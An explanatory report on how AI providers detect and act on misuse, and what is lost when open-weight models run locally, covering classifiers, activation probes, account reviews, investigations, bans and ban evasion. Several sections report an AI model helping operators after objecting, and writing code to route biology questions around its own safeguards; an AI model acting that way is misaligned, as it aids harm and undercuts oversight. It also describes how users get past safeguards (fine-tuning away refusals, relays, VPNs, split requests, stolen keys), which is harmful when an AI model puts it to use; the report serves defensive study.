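# Misuse detection, enforcement and patching for locally run AI models

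## Hosted and locally run models, and the argument about what is lost

A hosted model runs on computers its provider controls, and people use it over the internet. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude, from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, are hosted. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are published for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai publish some of the strongest open-weight models. A locally run model runs from downloaded weights on machines the user owns or rents, and no provider sees the requests.

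The provider of a hosted model keeps four powers over it after release, called provider-side levers. It can detect misuse by checking requests and answers as they pass through its computers and by searching its records later. It can enforce its usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with the model, by restricting or closing accounts. It can patch its safeguards so that a trick that used to get past them stops working for every user. It can also roll back, replacing a deployed version with an earlier one.

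Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give an example of a rollback in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an older version of GPT-4o after outside evaluation found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Later that year, OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI could not reverse that release, and people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a public repository for model weights.

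### The path of a request

GPT-6 Astra, the hosted model OpenAI released in September 2026, can serve as the example because OpenAI has described its safeguards in some detail. Suppose someone asks Astra for help breaking into a company's network.

Each request to a hosted model comes from an account with a history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company rates as higher risk, in which the model declines a wider range of cybersecurity questions, and looser settings for vetted security researchers and life-science organisations. Safety classifiers, which are separate models, then screen requests or answers and can flag or block them. A fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower one, which sorts the answer by type of prohibited help and blocks the worst. Refusal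 training also teaches the main model to decline harmful requests. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers track patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes. If a pattern looks dangerous, the system stops sending text to the user until another check clears it.

Review continues after the model answers. Accounts that cross certain risk thresholds can go to a deeper automated review, and some of them to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then add monitoring, cut off the account's access to advanced biology or hacking abilities, or ban the account. The review draws on records of the account's past activity, although OpenAI retains no data under some of its commitments.

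There are several layers of safeguards because each one misses some misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. Such test sets are deliberately hard and don't resemble ordinary traffic, but the classifiers and account reviews have to deal with the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI also thinks some universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, probably exist for any model of this type, and it runs a round-the-clock team to investigate new ones.

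With a locally run model, the same request stays on the user's machine. The user downloads the weights once, loads them into a free program and types the question, and the model computes the answer there. There is no account, no outside screening, no log that a provider can read and no later review. Kim (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in biosecurity policy, that there is typically no way to know if someone plans a biological attack with such a model. Users can install their own safety classifier, and a business with customers to protect may well do so, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the model can trivially switch such a filter off.

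### What travels with the weights

Only the model, including its refusal training, carries over from a hosted service to a local machine. The provider's means of detecting misuse, enforcing rules and patching consist of servers, records and staff, which aren't in the download. These controls are easy to confuse with refusal training, because a user who gets a refusal can't tell which part of the system produced it.

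Refusal training is also the easier part to remove. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that once weights are out, safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply, and that a small number of harmful examples can undo it. The method is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which can add abilities as well as remove refusals. Kim explains why it takes so little: refusal training teaches a model not to use some of its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. (Knowledge that a model never acquired is a different matter, and its absence also travels with the weights.)

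Few people need to do this work themselves, because one skilled person can alter a model and everyone else can download the result. An uncensored model is a copy of an open-weight model that has been altered so that it no longer refuses requests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that there are thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss alone.

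### Three cases that people confuse

Open-weight models often run on a company's servers rather than the user's own machine, though debates about "open" and "closed" models tend to overlook this. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's open-weight model of August 2026, offers the same weights through companies that will run them for the user and through programs for running them at home. In the first arrangement, a host other than the developer has some control over how the model is used.

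| | Who can see the requests | Who can ban users or add safeguards | Who can withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed hosted model | Its provider | Its provider | Its provider, for everyone |
| Open-weight model served by a third party | The host | The host, if it chooses to | The host, for its own customers only |
| Locally run model | The user | Nobody but the user | Nobody |

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) divides the cases a little differently, into the user's own computer, a general cloud service where the user rents machines, and a company that specialises in serving models. The developer sees nothing by default in any of these cases. Specialised hosts know which models their customers are using, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. A rented cloud machine is closer to a home computer in this respect,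 so it counts as local here.

The cost of hardware pushes people towards hosts. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in early 2025 that the processors needed to run Meta's largest Llama model would cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek's v3 about $256,000. They added that small models derived from DeepSeek's work could run on a personal computer. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes, which Cornelißen (2026) calls a brutal hurdle in the German trade-press report *GLM-5.3*.

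### The argument in five premises

The argument that losing misuse detection, enforcement and patching is serious depends on five premises, all of which must be true. Researchers dispute each premise, some more than others.

1. The levers stop a meaningful amount of misuse. OpenAI's release of Astra rests on this assumption. Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking it for granted that a closed release is safer, since the safeguards on hosted models fail too. There is also a limit that no amount of monitoring removes: a search for flaws in software looks much the same whether an attacker or a defender runs it, so a provider may see every request and still not know which to stop. OpenAI itself calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in such fields.

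2. The levers are absent once a model runs locally. This is the least contested of the five. Tse and colleagues concede it, and their framework is a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which publishes open weights itself. What remains in dispute is how much use is local in the strict sense, given what the hardware costs, and how much the hosts and repositories could do in the developer's place.

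3. People who are blocked can and do switch to local models. The name for such a move, to another model or another method, is displacement. "Can" and "do" need separate evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, expect that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip safeguards, and worry mainly about highly motivated ones. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the very largest models is concentrated among well-resourced groups, but add that such a group can publish its altered version for everybody else. A blocked user has other exits as well, such as a fresh account or a competitor's hosted model.

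4. Local models are good enough for the switch to matter. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones; a month later Kim put the average lag at roughly three months. In hacking the distance has since shrunk. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks without human help, an ability that Anthropic had announced as a first in its own restricted model five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. However, the developer's own figures, which Cornelißen reports, also show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of two leading closed models at finding flaws and behind both at exploiting them. Whether that is "good enough" depends on the crime. A fraudulent email asks much less of a model than an attack on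 a well-defended network does.

5. Later defences do not catch what gets through. Harmful material usually has to pass through something before it hurts anyone: a social platform, a mailbox, a bank, a supplier of laboratory materials. Catching it there is downstream detection. Kapoor and colleagues point out that email filters can stop a phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. They are less hopeful about sexual abuse images of children, where the volume of generated material may overwhelm the police.

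The size of the loss depends on several factors multiplied together. As an invented example, suppose a provider blocks 1,000 serious attempts, half the people behind them move to a local model, the model is good enough for half of those, and later defences stop half of the resulting attempts. Then 125 attempts succeed that the provider's controls would have stopped. If only one in twenty people moves, the figure drops to about 12. So a person can accept most of the argument and still think the loss is small, or reject the argument for spam and accept it for bioweapons. This calculation may understate the loss for two reasons. It leaves out every threat actor (a person or group, criminal or state-linked, that sets out to do harm) who starts on a local model and so is never blocked. It also treats all attempts as equal, although the people who take the trouble to switch are probably more capable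 and determined.

### Marginal risk

The harm a locally run model does depends on what people could already do without it. A model that explains how a known poison works does harm only if the explanation was hard to get before. Kapoor and colleagues made this comparison the standard for the debate. They use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. Their six steps for estimating it are to name the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe existing defences, gather evidence of what open models add, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions.

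Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete, so those six could not on their own show an added risk. They then made preliminary assessments of two harms. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown a malicious user succeeding with an open one. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models ran on a phone or a laptop, users could fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and victims had already come forward. Developers had lost the same controls in both cases, so the two assessments differed because of the other premises.

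The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and was based on the models available then. Kapoor and colleagues expected such judgements to change as models improved, and GLM-5.3 is a good reason to redo this one.

The choice of baseline is a harder problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI companies have no shared one. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, companies use either the world before modern AI or the world with the riskiest models already available, without always specifying which. Against the second baseline, each new model can appear to add little risk while the total grows beyond what anyone would have accepted at the start. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, finds marginal risk a sensible idea in general but raises the same concern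 about companies that measure themselves against their rivals. When OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, it gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model added beyond existing technology, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The comparison included three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

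For these levers, the relevant comparison is between a hosted model, with its safeguards as they actually perform, and the same model with its weights publicly available. The result depends on what else people can already download. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, keeping the next one hosted does little to hinder a determined attacker. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to do the most intensive testing before release, with outside audits, when an open-weight model would exceed the best closed ones, and much lighter checks when it falls well below them.

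## How a provider detects misuse

A provider can't ban an account or fix a safeguard until it knows something is wrong. Providers look for misuse in a single answer as the model writes it, in the history of one account, across groups of accounts, and in what people outside the company have noticed. The wider searches take longer and cost more, but they find misuse that a check on one answer would miss.

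### Classifiers on requests and answers

A safety classifier scores how likely a text is to break a particular rule, and the system intervenes when the score passes a threshold. It does so before the user has the full answer, whereas an investigator usually gets involved afterwards.

Providers have to decide how much of an exchange the classifier reads at once. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes exchanges that got past both because each half looked harmless alone. For example, an answer in coded language may make sense only beside the request that set up the code. The researchers replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the request, then checks the answer alongside the request as the answer is being written. Testers found serious gaps less than half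 as often, but the new classifier cost about 50 percent more to run.

To reduce the computation needed, the same researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the large one, much as OpenAI does for Astra. The small one passes on about a tenth of the traffic. Its flags lead only to a second check, so Anthropic can set it to err on the side of flagging. This and other engineering changes cut the computation to less than a fifth of what it had been.

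These classifiers analyze only the current conversation, so they can't take into account who the user is or what that person asked in earlier conversations.

### Probes inside the model

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input instead of the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token a score:

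score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x values are the activations. The provider sets the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on examples labeled harmful or harmless. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

Probes add little computation because they read activations the model has to compute anyway. Having a second language model of similar ability read every conversation could double the cost of the service, according to Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

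The provider still has to combine the scores for single tokens into one judgment of the whole text. Averaging them works for short texts but fails for long ones, where a hundred harmless pages can dilute the score of one dangerous paragraph. Kramár and colleagues did better on long inputs with designs that pick out the highest scores. They also tried relying on the probe alone when its score was clearly high or clearly low, and passing the remaining cases to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone while sending about 8 percent of cases to the language model, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google now uses probes in Gemini, its hosted model. Probes remain fragile, however. They lost accuracy on types of input missing from their training, and they did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

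*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that Reflection AI built for its Beam model. The probe has a running memory, so each token's score also reflects earlier messages. The researchers trained it on conversations divided into separately labeled passages, so it can raise its score at a harmful request, lower it when the model refuses, and raise it again if the model later complies. They set thresholds to flag at most 5 percent of a set of harmless transcripts. In transcripts of AI agents at work, the probe then caught 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7 percent. The researchers used a language model to label the passages, so these figures measure agreement with how that model applied the company's policy.

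Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers pick up partly different signals, and that combining them was more robust than using either alone. Only whoever runs the model can add a probe, because the activations stay on the machine that computes them.

### Why most alarms are false

When misuse is rare, most of a classifier's flags are wrong even if the classifier is very good. In an invented example, a provider handles 100 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, which produces 95 correct flags and about 100,000 wrong ones. An employee who opens a flagged conversation at random has roughly a one in a thousand chance of finding misuse.

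The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (h × c) ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × w)

Here h is the share of all conversations that are harmful, c is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and w is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. In the example, h is one in a million. Raising c from 95 to 100 percent would add five correct flags but leave the 100,000 wrong ones. Lowering w, or searching a group in which h is higher, helps much more. If the abuse were more common, with 10,000 harmful conversations in the 100 million, nearly 9 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

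A second stage works because it searches only the flagged conversations, where harmful ones are more common, at about one in a thousand. If it keeps 90 percent of the correct flags and 0.1 percent of the wrong ones, about 86 correct flags and 100 wrong ones remain. About 46 percent of the remaining flags are then correct, and a small team can read them all. But the provider now misses 14 or 15 of the 100 harmful conversations, up from five with the first classifier alone.

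This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the second stage can easily clear wrong flags. A conversation that misled one classifier, such as one with a toxicology lecturer preparing a class, may well mislead another. If the second stage let through 1 percent of the wrong flags, 1,000 would remain, and only about 8 percent of all remaining flags would be correct.

Providers care about small differences in flag rates because they handle so many exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05 percent of live traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier system. Over 100 million exchanges, those rates would produce 50,000 and 380,000 flags. The 5 percent limit that Alfano and colleagues used would mean 5 million, but they had chosen harmless transcripts that were hard to tell from misuse, so ordinary traffic should produce far fewer.

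The more severe a provider's response, the more certain it needs to be of misuse. A short pause while another system checks an answer is a minor inconvenience to an honest user, but losing an account can do serious harm, so a single flag is weak evidence for a ban.

### The history of one account

An account's history can supply the missing evidence. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of honest conversations, an honest user who has 100 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of at least one wrong flag. The chance of three or more is below one in 6,000, if the errors occur at random.

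Repeated flags often come from lawful work. A security tester who runs the same kind of test every day may set off the same classifier each time, so her record will look worse the longer she works. Repetition suggests that the flags aren't chance errors, but someone still has to find out what is causing them. Vetting such users in advance, as OpenAI does for some security researchers, helps the provider interpret their flags.

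A provider also needs user histories because people can split a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests. Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that a provider can recognise such a project only by reviewing what the same user has obtained across separate conversations.

This kind of review needs records, and keeping them reduces privacy for everyone else. In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public test of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a tool for business customers with agreements under which the provider keeps none of their conversations. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the tool flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

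### Links between accounts

A person with several accounts can keep each account's history short and unremarkable. Providers therefore look for things that accounts have in common, such as a payment card, a network address or a distinctive piece of text. These links don't prove that one person controls the accounts, since everyone at a university can share a network address and thousands of strangers may copy the same prompt from a website. But reviewers can use them to decide which histories to read together.

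The text users send can reveal connections that their registration details hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a collection of cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a person in Bangladesh who produced fake political news through 29 successive Claude accounts. The operator's program always requested 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image descriptions, and Anthropic lists that format among the operation's identifying marks. In another case, the people behind three Iranian propaganda operations had registered with foreign phone numbers and masked their location, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation.

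Anthropic connected several people to an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group. Their accounts had no infrastructure in common, but they were using a shared AI agent, and the same instructions appeared in each of their workspaces. A search limited to payment cards and network addresses would not have linked them.

Comparing many accounts brings back the problem of rare events. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that monitoring across accounts caught split-up misuse earlier than checks on single conversations did, but that the advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew.

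### Human investigators

Investigators can ask who a user is and what the work is for. OpenAI describes its team as a mix of analysts, investigators and security engineers who combine the company's models with traditional investigative methods. Unlike the automatic layers, investigators can check what they find against sources outside the platform, such as company registers, news reports, social media and leaked documents.

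In June 2026, for example, Anthropic banned an account used to build a system for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Its investigators compared the system with a product brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had found in leaked files from the Colombian military. The close match in features helped them connect the account to a commercial surveillance company, a link they could not have seen in a single request for code.

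A provider may also see people planning a propaganda operation and writing its material, whereas social media companies usually encounter the operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic traced about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one Claude account and a French advertising agency before the sites had built a real audience. But a provider can't follow material once it leaves the service, so Anthropic's investigators rely on public research and data from other companies to learn where it went and whether anyone read it.

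### Tips from outside

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the team's sources of leads, which include its own detection tools and enforcement staff, intelligence partners, and publicly available information. Users can also report misuse, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats their reports as the second main part of the company's system, alongside automatic detection.

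Other companies are a useful source because each holds a different part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use more than one AI model. A lead from WhatsApp started the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which ended with bans for a network of accounts very likely based in Cambodia. OpenAI also told Anthropic about people who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier action against them, which led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics.

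In one case, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to help run the daily output of a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project, had reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. The user supplied pro-Russian, anti-French topics and talking points, and had Claude turn them into scripts and posts that would not read as machine-written. Russian state media coordinated with the station, and listeners heard the result as local journalism.

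Claude also did office work for the operation. It drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and wrote criteria for scoring employees' articles. The operators scored the articles, then asked Claude which employees to keep and which to dismiss. When Claude objected to the political weighting in the scores, the operators gave the weighting a neutral name and continued. They also tracked opposition politicians and forged government documents. Claude refused to name real people as militants, a request meant to get security forces to target them, and the operators switched to claims from anonymous sources.

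Anthropic identified the network after a tip from INPACT, the organisation behind All Eyes on Wagner. INPACT's reporting independently confirmed who the people were. Anthropic's investigators then linked the operator to a Wagner influence branch that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023. They removed the account and built automatic detection for similar behaviour.

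The tip mattered because most of the material looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist, and writing a radio script that criticises France breaks no rule. The operation was covert because of who directed the station and who was hiding it, and people who had studied Wagner for years could recognise that better than any classifier. Missing the forged documents would be harder to excuse, since they were visible in the requests. Anthropic doesn't explain whether its own systems had flagged any of them before the tip.

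### What Anthropic learned from 832 banned accounts

A provider can also use what its investigations find to improve its automatic layers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers selected those with enough detail to match the users' activities to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They wrote a summary of each account's activity and extracted 13,873 observations of techniques from the summaries.

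The most widely repeated result is that 560 of the accounts, or 67.3 percent, used Claude to develop malware (malicious software). That percentage is a share of the selected group, not of Claude's users, all banned accounts or cyberattacks, and it doesn't show that anyone went on to use the malware. The median account used 16 techniques, so the percentages for different techniques overlap. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used AI to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into.

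Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They added the three parts rather than multiplying them, so that someone with working malware and no known victim would still get a substantial score. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

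The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months of the study to 56 percent in the second six months. The study interprets this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, and cites an increase in requests for help inside networks that the user had already entered. It acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. Selection could also have contributed, because if investigators documented serious cases more fully as the year went on, more of those cases would have qualified for the study.

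The study found that the traditional warning signs, the number of techniques an account used and the user's technical skill, were only weakly related to the rest of the risk score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, gives an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It had used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. The group stood out because it had set up Claude to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help.

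Anthropic used these findings to update its classifiers and extend its probes to the techniques associated with high scores. It is also developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous activity, which the MITRE catalogue doesn't yet cover. Its automatic systems now screen everyone's traffic partly on the basis of a few hundred cases that people examined closely.

The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, and a tiny number compared with its total bans. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and the company put the figure for the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million. Those totals include other violations, such as using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it, so they don't measure how common cyberattacks are.

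### Why the record shows only what the provider caught

The number of misuse cases a provider catches is the number that exist multiplied by the share it detects, but outsiders learn only the number caught. If a provider reports 100 cases one year and 200 the next, misuse may have doubled, or it may just as well have stayed the same while the share detected rose from 20 to 40 percent.

The cases are also not a random sample. An operator who carelessly names his employer in conversation is more likely to end up in a threat report than a careful one. When a provider trains its detectors on the cases it has found, it gets better at finding similar ones, which may skew its picture of misuse further towards familiar kinds. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report aren't typical, and that it chose them because they were notable and new.

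An absence of cases is ambiguous for the same reason. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and points out that their safeguards greatly limit harmful hacking. The safeguards may well have kept attackers away, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if attackers had used the models and evaded detection.

A provider can use outside tips to estimate roughly how much misuse it misses. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the provider already knew of 15 of them, its detection rate for such operations would be about 75 percent. The estimate would be too high if outsiders and the provider tend to notice the same conspicuous operations, and it would be of little use for crimes that leave no public trace. Still, it would be better evidence of the detection rate than a count of bans.

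Published cases of misuse come overwhelmingly from hosted services because those services have logs and staff to read them. Once an operation runs locally, its requests no longer reach a provider that could count them, as happened with a Malian government surveillance platform described in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). Hosted models would therefore dominate the published record even if most misuse took place on local ones, which affects any comparison between the two.

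## How a provider enforces its rules, and how banned users return

A provider that finds misuse has to decide how severe a response the evidence supports, from a warning to a police report. Most of these responses act on an account, but the provider is trying to stop the person using it, and this causes many of the difficulties of enforcement.

### From a warning to a police report

Anthropic's transparency page, *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among the company's responses to a violation. A warning suits a user who may not have known the rule. A provider can also leave the account open but restrict what it can do, as OpenAI sometimes does.

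Banning one account achieves little against someone who has several. In cases of weapons development, Anthropic banned every account it could link to the people involved. One Russian group, which was writing software for a swarm of attack drones, had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic also bans whole organisations. When it finds a network of resold accounts, it tries to identify the company behind them so that it can act against the company as well.

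Providers also block entire countries. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, and OpenAI blocks Russia and North Korea. People get around these blocks with VPNs, which make their traffic appear to come from somewhere else. But a regional rule is useful even when people evade it, because it lets a provider close an account without proving what the user intended. For example, two researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that they described in largely medical terms. Anthropic's biology classifier allowed most of it, as designed. Anthropic banned both researchers in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region.

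Identity checks make it harder to open a replacement account. Anthropic can demand proof of identity from accounts that seem to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail. OpenAI has tried to limit the number of accounts per person. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that in early November 2026 the company began restricting how many paid accounts could share a device or payment card. A new OpenAI usage policy, due to take effect on 20 November, required intermediaries that pass on access to its models to obtain approval. Criminals can still get past identity checks. One group Anthropic investigated did so at other online services by taking over sessions in which real people had just proved who they were.

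A provider can limit a model's most sensitive abilities to users it has vetted. Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that this was the only safe way to offer help with advanced biology, since a classifier can't reliably detect how someone intends to use the answer to a technical question.

Companies also send each other indicators, which are identifying marks such as web addresses, account names and patterns of behaviour. For example, Anthropic found a Chinese studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and gave Apple and Google details they could use to find the apps in their stores.

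Providers refer serious cases to the authorities. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for material on child sexual abuse, in the first half of 2026. Most concerned uploaded files that matched known images. In cases of hacking or propaganda, companies often say they shared information with governments, but they rarely disclose the outcome.

### The public record

In February 2024, OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse it had stopped. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. A network can be a large scam centre or a handful of accounts with one operator. Ten of the cases came from the June 2025 report, which included fake job schemes and propaganda operations.

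The reports have continued through 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) added seven case studies in February, including a Cambodian romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described an operation that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. In August, the company banned Russian accounts that had used VPNs to run an influence operation, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that the company also banned accounts belonging to a scam campaign in Poipet, Cambodia, that month and blocked new registrations.

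In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that had placed almost 100 articles under false names. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-step scale of how far propaganda spreads. The company had not disrupted an operation at that level before.

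Google publishes no comparable count. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes state-linked groups from China and North Korea that used AI to look for software flaws. One North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test attacks on them. Google disables malicious accounts on Gemini and uses what it learns to change its classifiers and the model.

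Anthropic's best-known case is the spying campaign it exposed in November 2025. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about thirty organisations and breached a few. Anthropic spent about ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Claude did most of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, including people acting alone.

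Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic objects to it when a competitor does it covertly and on a large scale. The report includes nine influence operations, six weapons cases, five biology cases and distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies.

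Most people behind the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 will never appear in such a report.

### Returning after a ban

In October 2024, OpenAI exposed Stop News, a covert influence operation from Russia that appeared to be the work of a marketing company. A year later, it reported that the operators had returned and that it had banned a new set of accounts. The operators were still supplying websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain, but they made far fewer images with ChatGPT and used it mostly for text, including scripts for short news videos. They also had it write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators, so part of their production no longer depended on OpenAI.

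OpenAI found that large scam centres very often change some details and try to restart after a ban. Other operators move to a competitor. In 2025, OpenAI linked the people behind an influence operation it had disrupted the year before to another that Anthropic had exposed.

In one of its biology cases, Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Its investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026, they banned all associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the platform's relays, and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. The scientists kept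 accessing Claude through partner services that retained no data.

The ban had failed, but the classifier still had some effect. The developer now sent biology questions to models with looser safeguards, and wrote a test to check that questions Claude would normally reject never reached it. But Claude wrote much of the code for this setup, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals, and kept helping to edit the chikungunya research.

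Large organisations can prepare for bans. Anthropic found that people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning for training Alibaba's models. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second set. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in this campaign between May and July 2026.

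Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers using ready-made tools for the same purpose. One group linked to China tried to automate opening and cancelling premium accounts, and another pooled accounts from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic behind a relay. Losing one account from a pool barely interrupts the work. Operators also exploit free trials, which makes replacements cheaper. The relays leave traces in network data, and Google recommends that providers use those traces to find the accounts behind the relays.

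### Stolen keys and resellers

A banned user can also use someone else's account. Businesses connect their software to a hosted model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the paying customer. Anyone who steals the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the provider's records will show the customer's name.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it, took AI keys from several victims. They used one of those keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which contained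 people's political opinions. The requests blended in with those of the keys' real owners.

The thieves had taken these keys from Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic found no break-in to its own systems. A ban in such cases would cut off the victim, so the provider has to cancel the key instead. The customer has to find out how the key leaked, or the thief may soon have the next one. The customer may notice the theft before the provider does, for example from an unexpected bill.

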